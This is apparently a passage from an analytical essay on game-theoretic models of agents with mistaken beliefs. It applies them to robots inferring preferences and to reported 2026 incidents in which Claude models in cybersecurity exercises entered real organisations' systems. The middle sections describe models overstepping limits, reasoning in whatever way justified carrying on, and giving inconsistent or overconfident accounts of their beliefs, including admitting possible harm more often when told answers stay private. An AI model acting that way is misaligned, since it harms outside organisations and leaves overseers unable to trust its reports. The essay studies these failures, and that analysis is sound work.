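The robot in their model expects people to choose better options more often, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of each option's value. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the flashy packet is worth 2 to her and the plain one 0, or the reverse. If she saw only the flashy packet but the robot wrongly thinks she compared the two, one purchase raises its probability that she prefers the flashy one from 50% to 88%, and three purchases raise it to 99.8%. If the robot knows she saw only one packet, the probability stays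 at 50% however many times she buys it.

A robot that infers what a person wants from her choices may be wrong about which options she had. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would choose the same thing from her actual list of options and the robot's list, and the robot is as likely to have the longer list as the shorter one, the errors cancel out on average. The worst cases arise when each list contains options that the other lacks and the best option is only on the robot's list. The person's choice can then be the worst option on the robot's list, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what she wants.

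In one simulation, a person shows a robot how to move through a grid that contains lava. She considers only routes that end at the goal, all of which cross some lava. The robot assumes that she also considered and rejected a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal, so it badly misjudges what she values. If she had taken a route that the robot hadn't considered, it could at least have noticed that its model was wrong.

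When developers train a language model on people's choices between two answers, they know which answers each person saw. But they can still misinterpret the choice. If a person picks the better-looking answer without noticing an error in it, she hasn't really compared the two, and the training process may treat her choice as approval of the error.

### Mistaking a test for the real thing, and the reverse

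Developers test AI systems in invented situations, so a system can mistake a test for a real situation, or the reverse. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning referred to being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

That figure measures what the model wrote. A model that suspects a test while it is being tested is right about its situation, so the rise could mean that it was getting better at recognising tests, or that it was mentioning tests more often whether or not it was being tested. To tell which, one would have to check how often the model makes the same remark during real use.

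The opposite error came to light in July 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had given several of them security exercises against fictional targets. Its instructions said that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, the models did have access, and they entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what each model took the situation to be:

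| Model | What it took the outside systems to be | What it did as signs of reality appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | real, but part of the exercise | carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | simulated | considered that they might be real, rejected the idea and carried on |
| Internal research model | simulated at first, later real | stopped |

The first two models each left something different out of their subjective games. Claude Mythos 5 described a game with no outsiders. When other people's automated systems reacted to its actions, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise. It even took the date, 2026, as a sign that the setting was staged. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company on the other side was real but assumed that attacking it was allowed.

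Better observation might not have corrected either of them. Anthropic points out that such exercises often include realistic details, so a target's realism is weak evidence that it is real. Opus 4.7 also needed information about what it was permitted to do, which it couldn't have got by examining the target closely.

Anthropic said in July that the models had acted on a false belief and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In September it withdrew part of this, writing in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it shouldn't have relied on what the models said to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

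The main evidence comes from experiments on the record of the Mythos 5 run. Researchers showed separate copies of the model one piece of evidence at a time, without the rest of the run, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly read the evidence that way only about 1% of the time. It could therefore recognise the signs in isolation, but rarely did so during the task.

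The researchers also reran the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan. It said the systems might be real in about 11% of reruns, and in about 88% when the researchers added evidence that they were. It went beyond the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original route every time.

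The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually carried on in Anthropic's reruns. The company also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, that model said in 79% of its answers to later questions that the system it had entered was built for the exercise, and in the other 21% that it was a real machine included in the exercise. It never said that the system probably belonged to an unrelated organisation.

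The company that makes the models reported these findings, and it relied heavily on language models to classify the results. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate.

The same difficulty affects tests of whether newer models have improved. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated. The results therefore don't show what they would do if they thought it was real, or how often they would wrongly call a real environment simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a dispute over a separate incident, in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos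 5. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested.

### Whether there is one model to be wrong

The formal tools for modelling mistaken players all assume that the player has a definite view of the game. A language model may not have one, in which case "it thought that this was a simulation" describes how the analyst chose to model the system more than it describes anything inside the system.

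Some of Anthropic's results support this objection. Mythos 5 often answered differently when the researchers asked "What's going on?" than when they asked whether it was connected to the real internet. It admitted possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of the time when told that its answer would stay private. In one exchange it put the probability that its target was real at 5%, but when the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less. An incomplete-information influence diagram requires each player to be certain of her own beliefs, and it is hard to say which beliefs to assign to Mythos 5 here.

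How often the agent admitted that its actions had real effects also depended on when in the run it was asked. The rate peaked at about 88% soon after the agent settled on its plan and fell to about 15% within the next 200 actions. It later dropped almost to zero, then jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the record of the agent's earlier work. Learning is unlikely to explain the falls, because most of the evidence pointed to real effects rather than a simulation.

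A reminder of the rules had a similarly short effect. The model stopped 90% of the time when the instruction to stay within the exercise was the last thing it read. That fell to 40% when three more turns of its own activity followed the instruction, although the rules were the same and the reminder was still in its context.

As with hypergames, an analyst can still find some subjective game that fits such a system. Richens and colleagues note that one can assign beliefs and payoffs even to an agent that acts at random. Their own method would recover an agent's subjective model if the agent were nearly optimal under that model, but this assumes that the agent is consistent, which is in doubt.

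Behaviour alone also can't separate beliefs from payoffs, as in Ann and Bob's bet on a coin. A model that is sure it is in a simulation may do the same thing as one that suspects it isn't but gives harm little weight. Anthropic used tools that translate Mythos 5's internal activity into words, and found only weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

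Halpern and Rêgo's games with awareness already allow a player to believe in a different game at each point where she moves. An analyst could go further and treat every point in the run as a separate player, as Selten did with each type of a player. But a model with a new game at every step would fit any record and predict nothing.

A better check is to ascribe one simple game to the agent and see whether it predicts what the agent does when the evidence changes. If Opus 4.7 took its target to be real and permitted, signs that nobody had authorised the attack should have made it stop more often, and they did, by a large margin. If Mythos 5 took its target to be simulated and would not have harmed a real one, growing evidence that the target was real should also have made it stop more often. That evidence changed what the model said but made no significant difference to its actions until the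 evidence was unmistakable.
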